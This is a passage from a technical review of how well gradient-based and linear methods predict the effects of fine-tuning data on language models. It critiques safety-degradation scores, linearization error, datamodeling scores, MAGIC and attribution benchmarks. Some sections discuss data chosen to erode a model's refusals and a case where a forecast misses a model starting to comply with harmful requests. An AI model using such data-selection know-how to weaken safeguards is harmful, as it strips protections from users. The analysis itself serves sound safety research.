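| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
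| Alpaca Random 100 (instructions) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 (school maths) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 (selected instructions) | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky Financial Advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad Medical Advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (harmful answers) | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Alpaca Top 100 is the set of instruction examples that He and colleagues picked by gradient matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Springer and colleagues group it with the two advice datasets as "seemingly benign".

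With full fine-tuning, the score was high for the two advice datasets and Pure Bad, and much lower for SamSum, GSM8K and the random Alpaca examples. It did not clearly separate Alpaca Top 100 from the benign sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied. This failure matters more than they acknowledge, because Alpaca Top 100 is the only one of the seven datasets that looks harmless but was chosen to do damage, so it is the only real test of whether the score finds hidden danger. A reader could spot the bad advice in the two advice datasets without the score. GSM8K is also a problem for the score, because they describe its overlap as low, but it raised Qwen's rating to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 for Alpaca Top 100.

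Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The paper suggests, without testing either explanation, that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so that a Fisher matrix computed before training no longer describes the model well, or that the score needs the acceleration term. LoRA also produced the two worst results in the table, 4.89 and 4.71 on LLaMA, so the score fails in a setting where the damage can be severe.

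Springer and colleagues' score cannot be computed from the fine-tuning data alone, because it depends on $\Delta W$, the weight change after fine-tuning. They nevertheless call it prospective and say that it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. Once the model is trained, one can test it directly on harmful requests, which is how they obtained their harmfulness ratings. The score could still be useful before deployment for a skill that has no good test set.

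One could compute it before training by replacing $\Delta W$ with its first-order forecast, the summed gradients of the candidate data at the starting model. The paper does not test this, and its theory suggests that the forecast would miss the most interesting cases, because initial orthogonality means that those gradients have almost no overlap with the sensitive directions. A forecast would also need the acceleration $(\nabla g)\,g$. The paper recommends estimating the strength of this acceleration before training, but also says that doing so takes a prohibitive amount of computation. In principle it takes one Hessian-vector product, which automatic differentiation can compute in a small multiple of the time needed for a gradient.

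The experiments therefore leave most of the theory untested. Springer and colleagues did not measure initial orthogonality or curvature coupling, and they rated harmfulness only after training, so we can't tell from the ratings whether damage grows as $t^4$. They did check low-rank sensitivity and found that the Fisher eigenvalues fall off sharply. But they built the matrix from 100 gradients, one per answer, so its rank would be at most 100 out of 4,096 for any model, and only the fall within the first 100 eigenvalues is informative.

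## Measurements of the approximation error

Researchers can measure how accurate a linear forecast is for a particular model: they compute the prediction, update the model and compare the two. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one of the model's outputs on an input $x$, such as a logit, the raw score that a language model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. When the parameters move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$,

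$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0) + \epsilon(x).$$

The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is the linearization error.

Published figures for this error are hard to compare because researchers divide it by different quantities. If fine-tuning raises an output from 10 to 10.4 and the linear approximation predicted 10.1, the error of 0.3 is about 3 per cent of the output but 75 per cent of the change. Only the second percentage measures how well the approximation predicted the effect of fine-tuning.

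Researchers also obtain the final parameters $\theta$ in different ways. Some fine-tune the model and put the resulting parameters into the formula. This tests the expansion but not the forecast, because the final parameters aren't known before training. Others train a linearized copy of the model separately and compare its outputs with the real model's, which is a harder test.

### One update to one layer

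In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested single updates to the language model Qwen3-4B, using 100 facts from a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. For each fact, they computed the gradient $g$ of the correct answer's logit with respect to the parameters of layer 10, then moved those parameters a distance $s$ along $g$. To first order, this should raise the logit by $s\|g\|$. They fitted a line relating the actual changes to the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right size on average, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation between facts that the line explains.

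| Step $s$ | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Each gradient is rescaled to length one, so the step is a distance in parameter space, not a learning rate. Up to a step of 0.01, the errors look like the effect of curvature. A second-order term makes the relative error grow in proportion to the step, so a shortfall of 11 per cent at 0.01 implies one of about 1 per cent at 0.001, which matches the measurement. The slope at the smallest step is slightly low, probably because of rounding error.

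At 0.1, the actual rise is about a fifth of the predicted rise. For choosing data, the fall in $R^2$ matters more than the fall in slope, because a forecast that overstates every change by the same factor still ranks the changes correctly. The ranking would be nearly intact at 0.01, but most of it is lost at 0.1.

This was an easy test for linear prediction, since each update followed the gradient of the logit being measured. Data selection requires predicting how training on one example changes the output on another. If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.1, the predicted change for the same step is a tenth as large as if they were identical, but the curvature term may not shrink. An error of the same absolute size would then be 110 per cent of the prediction instead of 11 per cent.

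Some of these cross-effects look strange, such as those between facts and their negations. Chang and colleagues compared the last-block and output-layer gradients of 410 facts with those of their negations. The average cosine was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.62 in Olmo-3-7B. To first order, teaching Qwen3-4B to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" therefore also makes "Paris" a more likely completion of "The capital of France is not". The step-size test covers only the trained fact, so it doesn't show whether a real update has this side effect at the predicted size.

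### Whole training runs

The idea of forecasting a whole fine-tuning run from the starting gradients is older than its use on language models. Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, used it to forecast how many steps an image classifier would need. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, the linearized model's training loss after $t$ steps has a closed form:

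$$L_t = \sum_k e^{-2\eta\mu_k t}\,(\delta\cdot v_k)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the vector of initial errors on the training examples, and $\mu_k$ and $v_k$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the starting model's tangent kernel on those examples. Each component of the error decays at its own fixed rate, so the starting kernel determines the entire loss curve. For the logarithmic loss that classifiers normally use, they solved the equations numerically.

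"Predicting Training Time Without Training" (Zancato et al., 2020) tests predictions of how many steps fine-tuning takes to bring the loss within a chosen tolerance of its value at step 150. The networks were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on tasks with five classes and up to 150 images per class. In 95 per cent of cases, the prediction was within 13 per cent of the actual number of steps for full-batch gradient descent and within 20 per cent for stochastic gradient descent. Making the prediction took 30 to 45 times less computation than training.

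The errors grew with the learning rate and with stricter tolerances. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the average forecast was off by 5 to 10 steps at low learning rates and by 6 to 21 steps at a high one, depending on the dataset. The error was consistently higher for a texture dataset. Zancato and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset is far from ImageNet, so the network's features have to change more.

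The weights of the linearized and real models could follow substantially different paths even though their outputs agreed. Zancato and colleagues found that predicting the weights directly gave much larger errors than predicting the outputs. This is good news for gradient similarity, which needs only the outputs. With the logarithmic loss, the predicted and actual loss curves sometimes differed visibly, but the estimated training time was still right because both curves flattened at a similar rate. An accurate estimate of when the average training loss levels off is therefore weak evidence that the linearized model predicts any single output well.

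Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, put a bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearized copy. They add a penalty to the training loss, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, which pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. For squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps, their bound after training time $t$ is

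$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\| \le 2L^2R\left(\frac{4MR}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $f_t$ and $\bar f_t$ are the outputs of the real model and the copy on the training data, and $R$ is the size of the starting model's error on that data. $L$ limits how fast the outputs change as the parameters move, and $M$, the curvature, limits how fast the gradients change. These limits only have to hold within some radius $r$ of the starting parameters, and a penalty of at least $2LR/r$ keeps training inside that region.

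The bound doesn't guarantee that a stronger penalty always brings the two models closer together. With $L$, $M$, $R$ and $t$ all equal to 1, the bound approaches 4 as the penalty goes to zero, is 2.5 at $\lambda=10$, and never falls below 2. If the model is perfectly linear, so that $M=0$, the bound is zero without a penalty and rises towards 2 as the penalty grows. This is because the proof applies the penalty only to the real model, so a strong penalty holds the real model near its starting point while the copy keeps learning. The penalty tightens the bound only when the curvature is large enough to outweigh this effect, roughly when $2MRt$ exceeds 1.

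Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base using LoRA, logarithmic loss and the AdamW optimizer, so their experiments fall outside the theorem's assumptions. They used two tasks: CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, the sentiment task. They measured how far the parameters had moved and the gap in outputs at one point in training.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
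|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

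They conclude that the penalty makes fine-tuning more linear with almost no loss of accuracy. This is fair at $\lambda=10$, where the gap is 24 per cent smaller than without a penalty on CoLA and 17 per cent smaller on SST-2, and accuracy hardly changes. But the gap shrinks much less than the distance the parameters move, which falls by 64 per cent on CoLA. On SST-2, a weak penalty ($\lambda=0.1$) reduces the distance by 37 per cent but makes the gap 22 per cent larger. So the distance moved is a poor guide to how linear the training was.

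The remaining gap isn't small either. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured how much the two models' predictions differ, using the KL divergence between their probability distributions. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without a penalty and still 0.43 at $\lambda=10$. For a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.54 is about that between a model that gives one answer a probability of 96 per cent and a copy that gives each answer 50 per cent.

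### Residuals in larger language models

The most reassuring measurements come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who use linear predictions to decide which datasets to train on together. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, they fine-tuned six models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on random combinations of three text-classification datasets. They used LoRA, adapter tuning (which inserts small trainable layers) and versions of both on a base model with weights rounded to 4 bits. They report approximation errors under 1 per cent for ordinary LoRA and adapters and under 3 per cent for the 4-bit versions.

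The error ratio divides $\epsilon(x)$ by the fine-tuned model's whole output, not by the change in output. If fine-tuning changes an output by only 1 per cent, a forecast of no change has an error of 1 per cent. The ratio may also use squared values. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, calls its measure the relative residual sum of squares, and the 2025 paper refers to an "RSS error". If the ratio does use squares, a value of 1 per cent corresponds to a typical error of 10 per cent of the output, and a value of 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

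Li, Zhang and colleagues also broke the ratio down by how far the parameters had moved, as a percentage of the length of the pre-trained model's full parameter vector:

| Model | LoRA, moved 0.05% | LoRA, moved 0.25% | Adapter, moved 0.05% | Adapter, moved 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.09% | 0.54% | 0.89% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.07% | 0.52% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.005% | 0.014% | 0.35% | 0.69% |
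| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.25% | 2.3% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

Several entries are well above 1 per cent. Adapter tuning moved the 1B model by 0.09 per cent on average, and its ratio was already 1.5 per cent at a movement of 0.10 per cent. There is also no steady trend with model size, since LoRA's ratio is higher on the 13B model than on the 1B one. Moving a model five times as far should multiply a curvature error by 25 and its square by 625, but LoRA's ratio grew only 3 to 17 times. Rounding errors or differences between training runs may contribute.

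The distances are less informative than they look, because the numerator includes only the adapter's parameters while the denominator is the length of the whole model's parameter vector. The percentage would be small even if the adapter had changed a great deal. The 2024 paper reports similar distances, 0.25 per cent for full fine-tuning and 0.19 per cent for LoRA, with ratios between 0.00001 and 0.001. But its starting model had already trained on all the tasks, which leaves less to learn and so favours a linear prediction.

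The group's forecast of test accuracy is a more direct check, because it doesn't use the fine-tuned parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues computed each training example's gradient once at the starting model, compressed it to 400 numbers and solved a small regression to estimate where training would end. Across 50 combinations of datasets, the predicted accuracy was off by 4.3 to 4.8 per cent on average, using about a hundredth of the computation, and its correlation with actual performance was at most 0.6. At an accuracy of 85 per cent, a 4.5 per cent error is almost four percentage points, which may be as large as the differences between combinations that the method has to detect.

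Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use the same kind of ratio, dividing by the whole output. They report errors of 1.0 per cent for an image classifier, 2.4 per cent for small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, 0.5 per cent for in-context learning and 0.4 per cent for simulated robot tasks. On the arithmetic tasks, TracIn scores had rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.32 with the results of retraining, so gradient dot products were not a good guide to which data mattered, despite the small output error.

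Zhang and colleagues also give ratios of 0.07 to 1.8 per cent for four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but these probably don't come from fine-tuning. The two tasks, SST-2 and a coin-flip puzzle, are the ones they use for in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. In their in-context learning experiments, they take gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. The ratios would then measure the error in predicting the effect of swapping one set of examples for another, and a small error there isn't evidence that the prediction is accurate when the weights change.

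### What a small average error can hide

The linear prediction can have a small average error and still miss a complete change in behaviour on a rare kind of input. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test prompts are harmful requests. On the ordinary prompts, the output is 20 and the linear prediction is off by 0.1. On the harmful ones, the output is the model's margin in favour of refusing. Fine-tuning moves this margin from +3 to −3, so the model now complies, but the linear prediction stays at +3. The absolute errors sum to 1,590 and the absolute outputs to 198,300, so the relative error is 0.8 per cent. With squared errors and outputs, it is 0.09 per cent. Either figure would count as a success in the studies of larger models, although the linear prediction was that the model would still refuse all 100 harmful requests.

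The language-model measurements above all used ordinary inputs: facts, grammar, sentiment and other classification tasks. Linear predictions should be less accurate for refusals, because the kernel theory implies that they are worse on answers the model almost never gives.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores individual training examples by how much they degrade a model's safety. The score approximates the change in an example's loss between two models, such as a starting model and its fine-tuned version, by the dot product of the example's gradient with the difference between the models' parameters. This approximation keeps only the first-order term, although the two models can be a whole fine-tuning run apart instead of a single step. Testing whether the higher-order terms are small enough to ignore would require measuring the error on harmful prompts and dividing it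 by the change in the model's margin between refusing and complying.

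## Retraining tests of predicted effects

To test whether a method can tell which training examples matter, researchers change the training data, use the method to predict how the model's outputs will change, then retrain on the changed data and compare the prediction with the result. A small average error in a model's outputs does not prove that the method can do this.

### The linear datamodeling score

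Removing one example among thousands and retraining usually changes the model less than changing the random seed does. *RL-IF* (2026), which applies influence scores to reinforcement learning, gives this as a reason for removing examples in groups. It tests 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, with 32 retraining runs for each.

The standard version of this test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. The prediction for a subset $S_m$ is the sum of its members' scores $\tau_i$, and the outcome $f(S_m)$ is the retrained model's output on a target example, such as its loss. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

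$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big[\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\big]_{m},\ \big[f(S_m)\big]_{m}\Big),$$

averaged over many targets. Suppose there are four training examples, a, b, c and d, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1, where a higher score means that the example should lower the target loss more. They form six subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Fall in loss after retraining | Actual rank |
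|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | 0.52 | 1 |
| a, d | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| b, c | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3 |
| b, d | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 6 |
| c, d | 0 | 6 | 0.12 | 5 |

Every rank is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the LDS is 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35) = 0.83. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not change it. A method with a high LDS therefore ranks datasets well, but it may not predict the size of any effect.

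Retraining is noisy, which lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that with $R$ runs averaged per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images, and at 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 on the images and 0.85 on the text with one run per subset, and 0.77 and 0.96 with five.

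Training at least twice on each subset makes it possible to estimate the noise from the disagreement between runs and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Using few subsets also biases the score. After correcting for this bias, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 did without the correction.

### Scores on fine-tuned language models

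Gradient methods score poorly on language models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. They compared gradient methods with two methods that use only the text, one based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) and one on a general-purpose text encoder (GTE-Small). Three of the datasets contain instructions (FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu), and the fourth, SafeRLHF, contains safe and unsafe answers.

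| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGra (influence function on compressed gradients) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| TF-IDF | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GTE-Small | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On the instruction datasets, the gradients carry a little information that the text methods miss. On SafeRLHF, the text methods did as well as the best gradient method, perhaps because unsafe answers are easy to recognise from their wording. Noise explains only part of the low scores. Even if the noise were as large as the effect of the data, a measured correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.26.

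Retraining the largest models a hundred times takes too much compute. *LoRIF* (2026) uses a test that needs less, the tail-patch score, which measures how much the target output improves after the model is trained briefly on the examples that a method ranks highest. This is close to a direct test of the one-step forecast. Across the methods tested, the tail-patch score rose and fell with the LDS, except for a method that compares the model's internal representations. The tail-patch score may therefore be reliable only for comparing gradient methods with each other.

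### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, obtained scores close to 1 by changing both what they predicted and how they calculated it. They predict how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, rather than how models trained on a dataset behave on average. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the same data always produces the same model.

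Each training example $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal and a weight of 0 removes the example. The final model's loss on the target is then a function $f(\mathbf{w})$ of the weights, and its first-order expansion around the full dataset is

$$f(\mathbf{w}) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

The predicted effect of deleting a set of examples is the sum of their derivatives with the sign reversed. These derivatives are hard to compute because a small change in one example's weight alters the model at one step and therefore every later step.

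MAGIC computes it exactly by working backwards through the run:

1. Train the model and save enough checkpoints to recover its state, including Adam's running averages, at every step.
2. Compute $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the target loss with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step at a time. At each step, reload the state and the batch, and work out how each example's weight affected the final loss through that step.
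4. Update $\Delta$ so that it gives the gradient of the final target loss with respect to the state one step earlier.
5. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

With plain gradient descent, the contribution of example $z_i$ at step $t$ is

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. TracIn has the same form, but it uses the target's gradient at the current checkpoint in place of $\Delta_{t+1}$. TracIn therefore measures how a step changes the target loss immediately, and MAGIC measures how the step changes the target loss at the end of training, after all the later steps have amplified or undone it. The factor $I-\eta H_t$ carries that information. With no curvature, $\Delta$ would be the same at every step.

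Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by training ResNet-9 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples. For Gemma-2B, the target was the loss on 32 MMLU questions. When they deleted a random 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The earlier methods TRAK and EK-FAC scored at most about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Both estimate influence from gradients of trained models. TRAK linearizes the model around its final parameters, and EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian in the influence function. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, whereas the other two methods' predictions were off by at least an order of magnitude.

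In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wrote an open-source version of MAGIC and repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retrained models and 50 targets. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. SOURCE approximates the backward pass by splitting the run into a few segments, and TrackStar compares compressed and normalised gradients.

The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because MAGIC differentiates a single training run and the test repeats that run with the same seed and batches. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate how an average run would respond, so they can't predict effects specific to this one. MAGIC's scores also aren't comparable with an ordinary LDS, where retraining noise limits how well any method can score.

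In all three settings, accuracy falls from close to perfect when 1 per cent of the data is deleted to visibly lower at 20 per cent. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature in the space of data weights, because deleting more data moves further from the full dataset, where they took the derivative. They argue that, because MAGIC's derivative is exact, no linear predictor could do much better near the full dataset.

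### Linear in the data, not in the parameters

MAGIC and gradient similarity rely on different linear approximations, so MAGIC's success does not by itself support the one behind gradient similarity. Gradient similarity from the starting model assumes that the output is linear in the parameters over the whole run. MAGIC assumes that the output of the finished run is linear in the data weights, for small changes to them, and the run itself can be non-linear to any degree.

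The LoRA example from the theory section shows the difference. The loss fell by $\tfrac12\sinh(2t)$ after training time $t$, while the prediction from the starting gradient was $t$. Suppose all the training examples are identical and $t=1$. Removing a share $p$ of them without changing the number of steps shrinks every gradient by that share, so $t$ becomes $1-p$. The table shows how much less the loss then falls.

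| Share removed | Real effect | Prediction linear in the data weights | Prediction from the starting gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0373 | 0.0376 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.626 | 0.752 | 0.200 |

The derivative with respect to the data weights predicts the effect of the small deletion to within about 1 per cent and overestimates the effect of the big one by a fifth. The prediction from the starting gradient is wrong by a factor of more than three in both cases. So MAGIC's almost perfect prediction of the effect of a 1 per cent deletion from a LoRA run on Gemma-2B doesn't show whether the run was lazy.

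MAGIC also needs three things that a forecast before training does not have:

- **A finished run.** The backward pass requires the states of a model that has already trained on the data. MAGIC can score an untried example, as TracIn can, but only as a small addition to an existing run.
- **A deterministic run.** Someone who retrains with another seed gets a different model. To predict the average model, one has to repeat the calculation over several seeds.
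- **A smooth run.** Doubling a small change in a data weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training recipes fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom added a constant inside the square root in Adam's update to keep the derivatives from blowing up, and Quirke and colleagues describe the setting as sensitive. Starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps also helps, but leaves out the influence of the earlier data.

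Each target needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. But a target can be the average loss over an anchor set, so the whole set needs only one pass.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, a size that people deploy. The model's developers had heavily filtered its training data, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them about biosecurity. MAGIC scored each token by its predicted effect on a biosecurity test. When the researchers removed the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and retrained, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent. This shows that the high-scoring tokens mattered more than random ones, but not that the scores predicted the size of the rise.

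### Why effects do not add up

All these methods predict the effect of a group of examples by adding up their scores. Quirke and colleagues state that their whole library relies on the assumption that removing a set has roughly the summed effect of removing each example alone. This assumption fails when examples are redundant or complementary.

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if the corresponding document is in the training data and 0 if not. If either document is enough for the model to answer a question correctly, the outcome is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2$. Removing one document then changes nothing, as with exact duplicates, but removing both makes the answer wrong. If the model needs both documents, the outcome is $z_1z_2$. Removing either one lowers the outcome by 1, so the two effects sum to 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. Adding fixed per-document scores can't give the right answer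 in every case, because a document's contribution depends on which others are present.

Random deletions rarely expose the problem. If two documents are redundant, randomly deleting 1 per cent of the data removes both about once in 10,000 draws. Deleting 20 per cent removes both about once in 25 draws, and deleting half removes both once in four. MAGIC's near-perfect scores at 1 per cent therefore don't rule out large errors when someone removes every example of one kind, as one would to stop a model from learning a harmful behaviour.

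How much this matters in practice depends on the task. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) compares additive and non-additive models of how outcomes depend on the training data. The additive model is a linear datamodel, which gives each group of examples one fixed contribution, estimated from real retraining outcomes. This gives additive scores a better chance of predicting well than estimating them from gradients would. The non-additive model allows interactions between many groups at once, but keeps the number of parameters small by writing the outcome as a sum of a few products.

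In one experiment, small transformers had to chain three arithmetic relations, a task that was designed to contain strong interactions. The data was split into 24 groups, some redundant and some complementary. After fitting on about 1,000 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the best interaction model had 89 per cent less prediction error than the linear one. In another experiment, which fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the linear datamodel explained 57.9 per cent of the variation in unseen outcomes and the interaction model explained 66.8 per cent. Including interactions improved the predictions there, but most of the variation that either model could predict was additive.

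Sun and colleagues tried a simpler change, giving more weight to the examples with the strongest individual scores when they scored a group. This improved LoGra's gradient scores only marginally, although it raised the average LDS of their own trained text encoder from 0.20 to 0.26. The low LDS of gradient methods on language models thus seems to come mostly from inaccurate scores for individual examples, at least for random subsets.

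### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Redundancy causes a different problem when the goal is to find the documents from which a model learned something. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to study this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the training documents.

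One task taught the model that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up value. The other taught it rules for sending objects to one of two queues based on a single property. Most experiments used 50 facts, each with $N$ differently worded documents, for $N$ up to 50. One version of the function task added distractors, one-line documents in exactly the test question's format but about a different function. For each question, Yu and colleagues ranked all the documents and computed the share of the $N$ correct ones that appeared in the top $N$. A random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

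| Method, function task | $N=1$ | $N=50$ | $N=50$ with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

BM25, a standard search-engine formula that needs no model, beat every gradient method. TRAK and EK-FAC became unable to find the responsible documents as more documents repeated each fact, and plain gradient similarity failed even without repetition. The benchmark favors BM25, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the correct documents. Raising $N$ also changed how often the model saw each document, from 200 times at $N=1$ to four at $N=50$, because training stayed at about 1,000 steps.

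### The factor that hides confident tokens

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. For a token with probability $p$, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. The negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is an alternative. Differentiating both with respect to $p$ gives $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

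The two gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient includes the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The tokens that state a fact therefore lose almost all of their gradient once the model has learned it. If the answer token has a probability of 0.99 and a filler word has 0.5, the factors are 0.01 and 0.5, so the filler is weighted fifty times as heavily, other things being equal. Averaging over a document of about 240 tokens further dilutes the answer token's contribution.

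They made two repairs: computing document gradients from the log-odds, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. For the plain dot product at $N=50$ with distractors, the share of correct documents found was:

| | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The dot product's bias towards short texts also favours the distractors, which have only about 12 tokens each. The repairs helped less on the queue-sorting task. Averaged over $N$, the dot product's score rose from 0.04 to 0.31 and EK-FAC's from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 found every document.

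The factor probably matters less in ordinary fine-tuning than in the benchmark, where training was intense enough to damage the models. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell from 49.5 per cent to 33.9 per cent after the queue task and to 19.7 per cent after the function task with distractors. Less intense training would leave fewer tokens with a probability near 1.

The repair also suits explanation better than forecasting. Training follows the cross-entropy gradient, including the factor, so a token that the starting model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 will move the parameters very little. A forecast from the starting model should therefore include the factor. After training, however, the factor gives little weight to the tokens the model learned most from, because the model now predicts them well.

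### Removing the documents and retraining

The documents that state a fact may not be the ones a model depends on to get it right. Yu and colleagues tested how well different methods find the documents a model depends on, using FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark with about 1.56 million training examples in which the model fills in a missing word. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. Each method picked 11,522 training examples to remove, the number annotated as stating one of the 50 facts. Yu and colleagues then retrained the model without those examples, using eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for the other two rows. Models retrained on all the examples got 86 per cent of the facts right on average.

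| Examples removed | Accuracy drop, published score | Accuracy drop, log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
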